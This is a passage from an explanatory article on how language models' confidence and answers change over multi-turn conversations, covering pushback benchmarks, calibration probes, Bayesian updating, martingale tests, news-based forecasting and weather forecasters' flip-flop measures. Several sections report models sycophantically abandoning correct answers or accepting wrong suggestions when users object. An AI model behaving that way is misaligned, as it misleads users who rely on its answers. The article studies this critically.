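Tran's results are less uniform. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single user message reduced the calibration error of stated confidence, increased that of word probabilities and made no difference when the model judged whether its own answer was true. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that calibration error increased on all three measures for the same model. Tran's messages included neutral requests and agreement as well as challenges, which may explain the difference. A report that a model became less confident doesn't mean much unless we know how confidence was measured and what the user wrote.

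### How MTCal corrects the confidence

MTCal is a probe, a small neural network that estimates confidence from a language model's internal activity. It averages the numbers in the model's last layer and turns them into one confidence figure, without changing the model.

The researchers grouped the answers at each turn by their original confidence and calculated the percentage of each group that was right. They then trained the probe to output that percentage. For example, if only half of the answers with about 80% confidence at turn 2 were right, they trained the probe to output about 50% for those answers. They used 800 questions from each collection for training, 200 to choose the best version and 1,000 for the final test.

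In the main comparison, MTCal kept calibration error below 10 points at the first two turns for all three models. It also worked nearly as well on SciQ and NQ when trained only on TriviaQA.

Training it separately for each turn mattered. A version trained on all turns together had an overall error of only 8.4 points for Llama on TriviaQA, but its error at turn 2 was 21.3 points. The overall error was low because good results on first answers masked worse results on later ones.

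A calibrated figure can still be uninformative. Over whole conversations on TriviaQA, MTCal improved Llama's Brier score only from 0.222 to 0.200, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. MTCal did help in an example about the first king of the House of Lancaster. The model answered "Henry IV", and MTCal's estimate rose from 65% to 75% as the model kept that answer when challenged. It fell to 44% when the model switched to the wrong answer, "Henry of Grosmont".

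The main limit of MTCal is that it needs access to a model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their commercial models. The companies could build something similar, but someone using ChatGPT can't. MTCal also doesn't prevent the model from changing its answers when a user pushes back. The researchers built a second method, ConfChat, to address this by using the corrected confidence to choose the words of each reply. With ConfChat, accuracy stayed fairly stable under pushback, but generating answers took more computation.

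### Repeated challenges

Users often object more than once. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) challenged six models from 2024 over eight rounds, either repeating one of eight messages or using all eight in random order. Zhang, Li and colleagues later adopted similar messages.

High initial accuracy didn't guarantee steady answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, 85%, but averaged 63% over the follow-up rounds. GPT-4o started at 78% and averaged 71%. Accuracy fell relatively little when the same message was repeated, but it dropped sharply for Claude and Qwen when the messages varied. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a friendly role to play, its average fell to 64%.

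The benchmark tests how models respond when their initially correct answers are challenged. A model that never changed its answers would therefore score very well, so the results don't show whether a model can revise a wrong answer after a valid correction.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and then wrote "Think again" nine times in a row. On maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point, and GPT-4.1 nano's fell from 30.3% to 24.6%. Writing "You are wrong" instead lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy to 19.1%.

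As a control, they repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without the extra prompt. Accuracy varied by only 0.2% to 2.8%, so the prompt probably caused most of the decline. But this control is weaker than Huang and Zhang's, because overall accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as long as as many become right as become wrong.

He and colleagues found that two rates could predict the declines fairly well. Let p be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and r the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If accuracy is now a, then

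next accuracy = a × (1 − p) + (1 − a) × r

and after many turns it settles at r ÷ (p + r), wherever it started.

Random switching could explain much of the decline. If a model sometimes abandons its answer to a five-option question and picks one of the other four at random, a wrong answer becomes right a quarter as often as a right answer becomes wrong. Then r = p ÷ 4, and accuracy settles at 20%, the same as random guessing. The maths problems had five options, and the estimated long-run accuracy was 25.8% for Gemini after "Are you sure?" and 21.8% for GPT-4.1 nano after "You are wrong", both close to 20%.

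Random switching should also help a model that starts below the guessing rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1 nano initially got about 10% right and gained roughly 2 points after being challenged. He and colleagues suspect that random switching explains this gain too. The owner shouldn't take the rise from 45% to 65% after "think again" as a sign of deeper thought unless the assistant can point to something it had overlooked.

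### Newer models

The best models of late 2026 resist pushback much better than those of 2024, at least when they can check the answer. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026), a student insists that correct work on an engineering problem is wrong, and the model passes if it still confirms the work. The table compares each model's pass rate with how often it solved the problems by itself.

| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed correct work despite pushback |
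|--|--|--|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

The weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, confirmed only 46.5%. Some of these failures happened because the model didn't understand the problem, so the weaker models gave in less often than the failure rates suggest.

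Simple doubt still changes some answers in other tests. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (August 2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and making false claims changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave up a correct answer in 18% of trials.

Even when newer models change their answers, their stated confidence may not show it. *Geometric Parrots* (October 2026) reports that three identical assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer, but no model's average confidence moved by more than 7.9 percentage points under any kind of pressure. In one version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 95.0% to 94.6%, Claude Opus 5 from 75.6% to 77.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68.4% to 76.3%.

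These figures again refer to whichever answer the model currently gives, so they can stay steady while the probability of the first answer falls sharply. The owner avoids this by asking about the same claim every time.

### When a model should give in

Disagreement is sometimes evidence. The owner may have dealt with this supplier for years, and "That sounds high to me" could reflect a dozen late orders that the assistant doesn't know about. An assistant that ignored every such remark would miss useful information.

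Bayes' rule shows how much the remark should count. Suppose the owner expresses doubt about 70% of the orders that turn out late and 40% of those that arrive on time. Starting from 70%, the assistant should move to

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.28 ÷ 0.49 = 57%

The assistant lowered its estimate by 25 points, from 70% to 45%, but only a 13-point drop would be justified. To justify 45%, the owner would have to express doubt nearly three times as often about orders that turn out late as about orders that arrive on time. If the owner doubts every estimate above 60%, regardless of the supplier, the remark is not evidence that this order will be late.

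An experiment can separate justified from unjustified yielding by offering right and wrong suggestions in the same words. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Their "stick-or-switch" test covered 17 models and three sets of medical questions. The model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the researchers offered it another answer, which was either right or wrong. A good model would switch only if the new answer was right.

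| Model | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 36.3% | 65.7% |

These results are for MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 70B accepted correct suggestions about equally often (right-hand column), but Llama also accepted more than a third of the wrong ones (left-hand column). Qwen accepted both kinds about equally often, which the researchers call blind switching. On harder cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions and GPT-4o accepted 53.0%.

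The same study tested whether models could keep a right answer as the researchers suggested the wrong options one by one. On MedQA, average accuracy was 57.4% when models saw all the options at once and 41.0% when the options came in sequence. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but Qwen 3 32B's fell from 70.2% to 5.9%. A model that decided by coin toss whether to keep its answer would still have the right one after four tosses 6.25% of the time, so Qwen may have been answering at random. That would be odd for a model that got 70% of the same questions right when it saw all the options, and it may have had trouble with the test's format.

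Guo and colleagues also report that models stuck to "none of the above" less reliably than to a right answer, with an average drop of 32.4 points on MedQA. But their table measures the drop from the models' ordinary accuracy, so its size is unreliable.

Testing right and wrong suggestions separately shows whether a model can tell them apart, but not how much it should trust a particular user. If a specialist's suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that can't judge them should usually accept them.

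In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by telling the model how reliable its adviser was. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from another AI with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

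This gives an exact standard for each case. If the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

If the adviser is right only 50% of the time, the advice shouldn't change the estimate. In the experiments, models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't allow. The model tested was mainly Gemma 3 12B, but others included GPT-4o and o1-preview.

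A user's opinion can also raise or lower a model's accuracy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), every model did better than its baseline when the user's opinion was correct and worse when it was incorrect. Larger models kept correct answers more often, but they weren't consistently better at correcting their mistakes.

It also helps to look at what a model does before it changes its answer. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. If we only counted changed answers, both models would seem to have given in.

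### The model's own earlier replies

When an assistant replies, its input includes everything it has written so far in the conversation. It therefore reads its first estimate of 40% before giving the second, and this can keep later estimates close to 40%.

Kumaran and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing the model's first answer with "xx" in half of the conditions. In the other half, the model could see its answer above the second question. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the answer was visible and it received no advice. The conditions with a hidden answer and no advice provide a baseline, since any changes there must come from random variation or small differences in the wording.

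A model is less likely to change an answer already in the conversation if that answer is longer. Huang and Zhang inserted an answer that the model gave only occasionally when asked afresh. If the model had ignored the inserted answer, it would usually have returned to its most common one. It changed its answer 53% as often as this baseline when the inserted answer was a bare verdict, and 37% to 40% as often when the verdict came with a written explanation.

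The quality of the explanation may not matter much. In a related test of resistance to pushback, filler text that only claimed careful thought produced much of the same resistance as a real argument of the same length. An assistant that writes three paragraphs supporting a random first guess may therefore stick to it more firmly than one that writes only the number. This could also make a series of estimates look smooth, because each new estimate stays close to the last one.

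It is less clear whether confidence rises or falls as a model builds on its own replies. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. As a control, each also answered the original question in five separate conversations.

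Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 points on average between the first and fifth replies. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was statistically significant. Nearly all of Claude's decline came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by an average of 9.4 points. Confidence in factual answers didn't change in any of the models.

This is thin evidence, because each model had only 15 follow-up conversations, five of them open-ended. Claude's decline had a p-value of 0.029, meaning that a change at least that large would occur about 3% of the time by chance. But with three models tested, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold about 14% of the time by chance alone.

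The calibration results are even less reliable. GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the five replies, but the values in between were 0.196, 0.484 and 0.059. In the control, Gemini's error fell from 0.327 in the first conversation to 0.005 in the second. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that the model's own replies suppress in a continuous conversation. But the control conversations were independent, so Gemini couldn't have learned from one to the next. Noisy scoring is a more likely explanation, especially since the open-ended questions had no single correct answer. Harshavardhan prepared 150 questions and recommends repeating the experiment with all of them.

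## Whether AI confidence follows the evidence

An assistant that keeps its estimate when a user objects without evidence may still handle real evidence badly. When the supplier's email arrives, the estimate should change by about as much as the email justifies. Researchers have tested whether AI estimates do this in guessing games, where every message adds a clue, and in forecasts of real events as news comes in.

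### Confidence in a game of hints

The secret-city experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues began with a game between two language models, a hinter and a guesser. The hinter was given a city and provided one clue per turn. The guesser responded with its best guess and whether any other cities still fitted the clues. A dialogue ended when the guess was right and the guesser indicated that no other city fitted. The researchers discarded dialogues that never reached that point, which left 1,625 turns about 223 cities. A second game, modelled on Twenty Questions, produced 1,848 turns about 226 things, such as a television.

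The researchers then showed the finished dialogues, one clue at a time, to four open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B). They also used two existing sets of quiz questions, GRACE and TrickMe, whose clues run from obscure to easy. A quiz question has only one possible answer from the first clue onwards, so the difficulty is knowing it. In the city game, the first clue may fit hundreds of cities, so even a player who knew every city on Earth should be unsure.

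Because the dialogues varied in length, the researchers recorded how far through each one a turn came. Turn 2 of 5 and turn 4 of 10 both count as 40%. They sorted the turns into B groups by this position and calculated

InfoECE = (1 ÷ B) × Σ |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

InfoECE is a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that groups answers by how much of the dialogue the model has received, rather than by confidence. Like ordinary ECE, it can be low even if the model's confidence is no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

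The other measure, Kendall's tau, shows how consistently confidence rises. It compares every pair of turns in a dialogue:

τ = (pairs in which confidence rises − pairs in which it falls) ÷ all pairs

Tau runs from −1, when confidence always falls, to 1, when it always rises. Stream A from the workshop (40%, 70%, 45%, 65%) has six pairs, of which four rise and two fall, so its tau is 0.33. Stream B has a tau of 1. A stream of 40%, 41%, 42% and 43% would also have a tau of 1, because tau ignores the size of the changes.

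These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game and on GRACE, with InfoECE in percentage points:

| Measure of confidence | InfoECE, cities | τ, cities | InfoECE, GRACE | τ, GRACE |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Stated by the model | 65.5 | 0.17 | 39.1 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 56.9 | 0.03 | 15.9 | 0.41 |
| Probability that the answer is "true" | 80.0 | 0.03 | 37.0 | 0.59 |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 11.5 | 0.67 |

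The model named the right city on 19% of turns, but its stated confidence averaged 81%. Asking it to reason before stating a figure didn't help much. One of those results looks like a mistake, because it gives an error of 96 points on GRACE for a model that answered 48% of turns correctly.

Confidence in the true answer usually rose more steadily, but it sometimes failed to rise. Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence in the true city had a tau of −0.11, so it fell slightly more often than it rose as the model received more clues.

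### Asking whether the clues settle the answer

In P(SUFFICIENT), their own method, the researchers show the model its answer and ask whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly right. The model must choose yes or no, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes". If a model guesses Bogor when Chiang Mai also fits the clues, it should choose "no", even if Bogor is correct.

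The method did best in the city game, but its advantage varied by model. With Qwen2.5 72B, the error in that game was 67 points for stated confidence and 28 for the method, but in Twenty Questions the two errors were almost equal, at 46 and 48. With Llama 3.1 8B on GRACE, agreement among repeated answers did better than the method, with an error of 11 points against 24.

P(SUFFICIENT) also measures the chance that the clues settle the answer, rather than the chance that a guess is right. If exactly two cities fit the clues equally well, a player should be 50% confident in either, but P(SUFFICIENT) should be close to zero. The error in the city game is low partly because most guesses are wrong until the clues have ruled out nearly every other city.

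The difference is larger still for the wheel hubs. No email can settle before Friday whether they will arrive by then, so a good P(SUFFICIENT) would stay near zero all week, even though 70% might be an excellent estimate of the chance of delivery. The owner could usefully ask the assistant what is still unsettled, but shouldn't treat the answer as a probability that the hubs will arrive.

### Placebo turns and summaries

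Confidence that rises through a dialogue may be following the clues or just the length of the conversation. To separate the two, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with a placebo turn, which adds a message but no relevant information. In the city game, the placebos were exchanges such as "Does the city have people living in it?" "Yes". Here are some of the average confidence figures from that game:

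| Model and measure | Before | After a placebo | After a real clue |
|--|--|--|--|
| Llama 3.1 70B, stated | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(SUFFICIENT) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of "true" | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, probability of "true" | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(SUFFICIENT) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of the 40 combinations of model, measure and game, and placebos did so in 18. Llama 3.1 8B became more confident when told that a city has roads or shops than when given a real clue.

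P(SUFFICIENT) should stay the same after a placebo, because the model has the same clues as before and they settle the answer to the same extent. The 14% for Llama should have stayed at 14%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues see the measure's tendency to fall after a placebo as a strength, since it shows that the measure isn't simply rising with the number of turns, but that's a generous reading. With Qwen2.5 72B, P(SUFFICIENT) fell about as much after a real clue as after a placebo, so it didn't distinguish between them.

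The researchers also replaced whole dialogues with a one-message summary of the clues. Accuracy barely changed. On Twenty Questions, it went from 25% to 27% for the smaller Llama and from 34% to 32% for the larger one. But confidence often changed a lot. P(SUFFICIENT) fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 35% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, while the larger Llama's stated confidence in its city guesses rose from 81% to 88%. Pasting a summary of an old conversation into a new one may therefore give a different estimate from the same facts.

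It is unclear whether summaries or full dialogues give better calibration. In the paper's appendix, summaries make P(SUFFICIENT) worse for the small Llama and better for the large one. However, the appendix lists errors on the full Twenty Questions dialogues of 7 points for the small model and 40 for the large one, while the main results list 41 and 13. The two models' figures look swapped, so the comparison is unreliable.

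### When confidence should fall

Tau gives its top score to a model whose confidence never falls. Confidence in the best answer should rise on average as evidence comes in, but it shouldn't rise at every turn. Suppose the clues leave three cities, with 60% on Chiang Mai and 20% on each of the others, and the next clue rules out Chiang Mai. The two remaining cities now have 50% each, so confidence in the best guess should drop from 60% to 50%, even though the model has more evidence.

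The choice of dialogues makes steady rises in confidence look more natural than they are. Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept only dialogues in which the guesser reached the right answer and ruled out all the other answers, so the evidence in each one eventually left no doubt about the truth. That requirement suits the game, but applying it to deliveries would be like testing an assistant only on orders that arrived on time. An assistant that raised its estimate of on-time delivery after every message would do well on that test, and only late orders would reveal its fault.

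New information in the owner's conversation may lower the estimate as well as raise it. If the supplier writes that a strike has closed the port, the estimate for Friday should fall sharply, but the assistant would lose points for this on a test that rewards rising estimates.

### Martingale tests on language models

For a fixed claim, the martingale property is a better standard because it allows an estimate to rise or fall and rules out only predictable changes. Researchers have applied it to language models in several ways, which differ in what the model reads between estimates.

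In an early test, described in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models read data the models had made up. They showed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral sets of random results, such as 50 flips of a biased coin, and had them continue the sequence. Invented flips contain no information about the coin, so the predicted chance of heads should be the same, on average, for the 75th flip as for the 51st. With 25 invented flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100, more of them drifted. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The paper gives the example of a drug company that asks a model to fill in the missing patients of a half-finished trial. If the predictions drift as the model invents patients, the company may stop or continue the trial because of information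 that doesn't exist.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test closer to ordinary use. Their models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, each time with their own earlier answers in the context. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately generated answers into the prompt at the start reduced the drift, and training the model to match its own later predictions reduced it further.

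An estimate that has stopped changing can still be a bad one. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but its most frequent answer from a long sequence was right only 50% of the time. Adding the five separate answers to the prompt restored accuracy to 78%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for asking once. The specially trained model had a lower error of 0.067 with five added answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound updating but doesn't guarantee calibration. This gives the workshop owner a reason not to trust a number just because it stops changing after repeated asking.

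In the third version, the model reads its own reasoning. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had GPT-4o rate the belief that a model expressed at each step of its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line through many such steps:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. For a sound reasoner, it should be zero, because the starting belief shouldn't predict the change. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model's reasoning tends to reinforce its starting belief.

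The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the contested opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a 50-point gap between two starting beliefs widens by about 2 points per step, and would reach 72 points after ten such steps. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings of the starting beliefs are unlikely to explain the positive scores, since they would tend to push the score down.

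On forecasting questions, combinations of model and prompt with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. This is a correlation across a small number of models and prompts, so it doesn't prove that entrenched reasoning caused the errors. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, the scores were mostly negative and none was statistically significant. The debates showed no clear sign of entrenchment, although their scores were also estimated less precisely.

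### Revising forecasts on news

Those martingale tests gave the model no new outside information. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested how models respond to news in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They collected 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from Metaculus, a site where people forecast events. Six small open models gave an estimate before and after seeing each item, and the researchers compared the revision with the change in the site's combined forecast over the same period.

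The models' stated estimates moved in the same direction as the crowd's at most 35% of the time. Picking at random among up, down and no change would match 33% of the time. The models did better when asked only which way the news should move the forecast, and the two largest reasoning models matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. Giving them all the earlier news as well as the latest item lowered those figures. All six models' estimates were also further from the crowd's after they read the news.

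Yuan and colleagues conclude that models revise their estimates too little, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the revisions were poor. They measured the size of revisions by the squared difference between the model's revision and the crowd's, which can be the same whether the model revises too little or too much. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't revise an estimate by 5 percentage points even if the news justified it.

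Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a different fault, in which reading news raised estimates across the board. They used 500 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and let small models search only news that had appeared before the forecast date. Just 15% of the events happened. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Forecast | Average estimate | Brier score |
|--|--|--|
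| Without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| With news | 49% | 0.250 |
| With fewer, more relevant articles and a reminder of base rates | 39% | 0.184 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 |

The news helped the model slightly in telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its estimates also rose overall, which hurt accuracy more than the news helped. The number of articles seems to have influenced the estimates more than it should have. When the researchers had the model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

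A forecasting version of the placebo turn added five articles that covered the topic without favouring either outcome. Average estimates rose by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the model and set-up, and the Brier scores got worse. Single forecasts also varied randomly, differing by 6 points on average between two identical runs, but that variation should cancel out over 500 questions and so shouldn't cause a rise this large in the average.

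In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), Karkar and Chopra similarly report that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others. Forecasts got worse when models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest news, or strayed from the question's definitions.

Stronger models can gain a lot from searching. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a forecasting agent that searches the web and revises its estimate after each step. It keeps a record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. On a sample of 80 questions, the starting values were market prices where available and 50% elsewhere. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.136, compared with 0.088 after the agent's revisions.

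Murphy also compared the agent with a version that kept its search history but no such record. On questions from prediction markets, where both versions could see the market price, the Brier scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro work out to about 0.045 without the record and 0.025 with it. The market price alone scored 0.034, so without the record the agent did worse than the price it had been shown. The record also helped Gemini 3 Flash but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why. With both Gemini models, separate runs on the same market question agreed much more closely when the agent kept a record, so the record may have stopped the agent's estimates from drifting away from the market price.

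In one of the traces, the agent worked on a 2025 question about whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July. It started at 50% and fell to 5% after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding the presidential order and a change at Google Maps, and stayed there for seven more steps. When it submitted its forecast, it dropped to 28%, reasoning that the site used fixed map images that take years to update. It made that last revision by combining things it had already found, without a new search result.

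The site didn't make the change, so 28% was more accurate than 65%. Including the final fall to zero, the stream's movement was 0.78, about three times its starting uncertainty of 0.25. By the limit given earlier, a sound forecaster could produce that much movement up to 32% of the time, so the stream alone doesn't show bad updating. The other four runs are more worrying because they missed the point about fixed images, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

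Murphy also tried replacing the agent's informal revisions with Bayes' rule. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, and Murphy used the ratio of the two ratings as the likelihood ratio. The best version scored 0.117 on the same 80 questions, which was better than the starting values but much worse than the agent's own 0.088. The method worked best when Murphy gave each piece of evidence only about a third of its calculated weight. That makes sense if search results often repeat one another, because using Bayes' rule counts the same story twice unless the likelihoods allow for the overlap.

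Models may still update too slowly when decisive news arrives late. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had models forecast 1,367 live events from prediction markets, giving every model the same news and market prices. As the outcomes approached, market prices adjusted to new information faster than the models' forecasts did. Together with the effect of neutral articles on small models, this resembles the human tendency to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The comparison is loose, though, because the two results come from different models and questions.

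## How weather services measure changing forecasts and what they found

Weather forecasters are reluctant to change a published forecast if they think they may have to change it back. At Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, this made some forecasters wary of automated forecasts, which they thought were less steady than their own. *Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Foley and colleagues, 2018) presented a measure that could test this belief.

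### The Flip-Flop Index

For a series of n forecasts of the same event,

Flip-Flop Index = (sum of the sizes of all revisions − range of the forecasts) ÷ (n − 2)

The range is the highest forecast minus the lowest. If the forecasts move in only one direction, the revisions add up to the range and the index is zero. A value above zero means the forecasts reversed direction at least once.

Stream A from the workshop (40%, 70%, 45%, 65%) has revisions of 30, 25 and 20 points, which add up to 75. Its range is 30 points, so its index is (75 − 30) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points. In stream B (40%, 50%, 60%, 65%), the revisions add up to 25 points, which equals the range, so the index is zero. An assistant that alternated between 0% and 100% would have the highest possible index, 100 points.

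The index also has a practical meaning. Suppose the workshop owner will buy hubs elsewhere unless the estimate is above 50%. In stream A, the owner plans to buy, drops the plan at 70%, revives it at 45% and drops it again at 65%. Someone who needed the hubs less urgently would have a lower threshold and might change plans only once. Here are the changes for every threshold that stream A crosses:

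| Decision threshold | Changes of plan | Changes after the first | Width of band × extra changes |
|--|--|--|--|
| 40–45% | 1 | 0 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| 45–65% | 3 | 2 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| 65–70% | 2 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The last column adds up to 45, and dividing by 2 gives 22.5 again. The index therefore counts the extra changes of plan across all possible users. In stream B, nobody changes plans more than once.

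Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021) explain the index this way in *Circular Flip-Flop Index* and admit that its assumptions about users are very simple. For example, it gives every threshold the same weight, so a swing between 60% and 80% counts as much as one between 5% and 25%, even if every user takes precautions at 10%.

A forecaster who says 40% all week gets a perfect score of zero on the index, whatever news comes in, and so does one who jumps from 5% to 95% and stays there. A sound forecaster will usually score worse, because uncorrelated revisions reverse direction fairly often. The ECMWF user guide says that among three successive forecasts, a flip-flop and a trend are about equally likely. A score of zero in stream after stream of estimates would suggest that an assistant was smoothing them.

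The index also ignores the outcome, so it can't measure accuracy. *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for the software library `scores`, demonstrates this with two artificial forecasting systems. Each made 10,000 series of seven daily temperature forecasts, and their errors were exactly the same size on each day. The index exceeded 1 degree in 19% of the first system's series and 85% of the second's. The first system was steadier because nearly all its forecasts were too warm. The second system's forecasts alternated between too warm and too cold, so someone who averaged them would have done better.

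The index also depends on the number of forecasts. If the owner asked twice more and got 65% both times, stream A's index would fall from 22.5 to 11.25, even though the earlier flip-flops would be unchanged. So it makes sense to compare only streams of the same length.

Analysts need other tests, such as the martingale tests, to find out whether revisions were justified. *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* derives properties that any sound series of revised probabilities should have and uses them to evaluate US National Hurricane Center forecasts.

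### ECMWF's inconsistency index

Weather centres never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so they run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and its spread is how much the forecasts differ from one another. The control is the run that starts from the centre's best estimate of current conditions.

Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, in *Forecast Inconsistencies*, studied the ensembles of ECMWF and Britain's Met Office from February 2007 to August 2009. Each centre produced a new forecast every 12 hours. The researchers compared successive weather maps for the same date:

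inconsistency index = average difference between the two maps ÷ average variation within the maps

Dividing by the variation makes it fairer to compare a map with sharp contrasts to a smooth one. The sign of the index shows whether values rose or fell overall. Because the index averages over the whole area, a rise in the west and an equal fall in the east would cancel out.

The researchers called a change a "flip" if it was more than half the typical size of changes for that kind of forecast, measured by the root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight. Two flips in a row in opposite directions made a "flip-flop", and three alternating flips made a "flip-flop-flip".

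If we judge each workshop stream by its own typical revision, a flip is a revision of more than 13 points in stream A and more than 4 in stream B. Both streams then have three flips, even though stream A's revisions are much larger. By this measure, the streams differ only in their number of flip-flops, with two in stream A and none in stream B.

One case that prompted the study was the forecast for northern Europe on 23 February 2008. Seven and a half days ahead, ECMWF's control run predicted a ridge of high pressure over Britain. Twelve hours later it predicted a more direct flow from the west, and 12 hours after that it predicted the ridge again. The ensemble mean, the average of all the members, showed the same jumps, but they were smaller.

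That was unusual, because over the whole period the ensemble mean flip-flopped less often than the control at both centres, especially for forecasts several days ahead. The control and the mean had similar numbers of flips, but we can't conclude much from this because each had its own threshold for a jump.

The control forecast and the ensemble mean from the same centre also jumped together much more often than forecasts from different centres did. At short range this is partly by design, because each centre sets its other starting conditions around those of the control. But the pattern persisted at longer ranges, and Zsótér and colleagues think this may show that neither ensemble fully captured the uncertainty in its forecasts.

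### Comparing whole ensembles

The mean of an ensemble can stay the same while its members move apart or closer together. To include such changes, Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, used a measure called divergence, which compares every member of one ensemble with every member of the next:

divergence = average distance between old and new members − ½ × average distance among old members − ½ × average distance among new members

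The last two averages include each member's distance from itself, which is zero. Here is how divergence works for some tiny ensembles that predict a storm's position along a coast:

| Old ensemble | New ensemble | Change in the mean | Divergence |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 km and 100 km | 50 km and 150 km | 50 km | 25 km |
| 45 km and 55 km | 95 km and 105 km | 50 km | 45 km |
| 0 km and 100 km | 40 km and 60 km | 0 km | 20 km |

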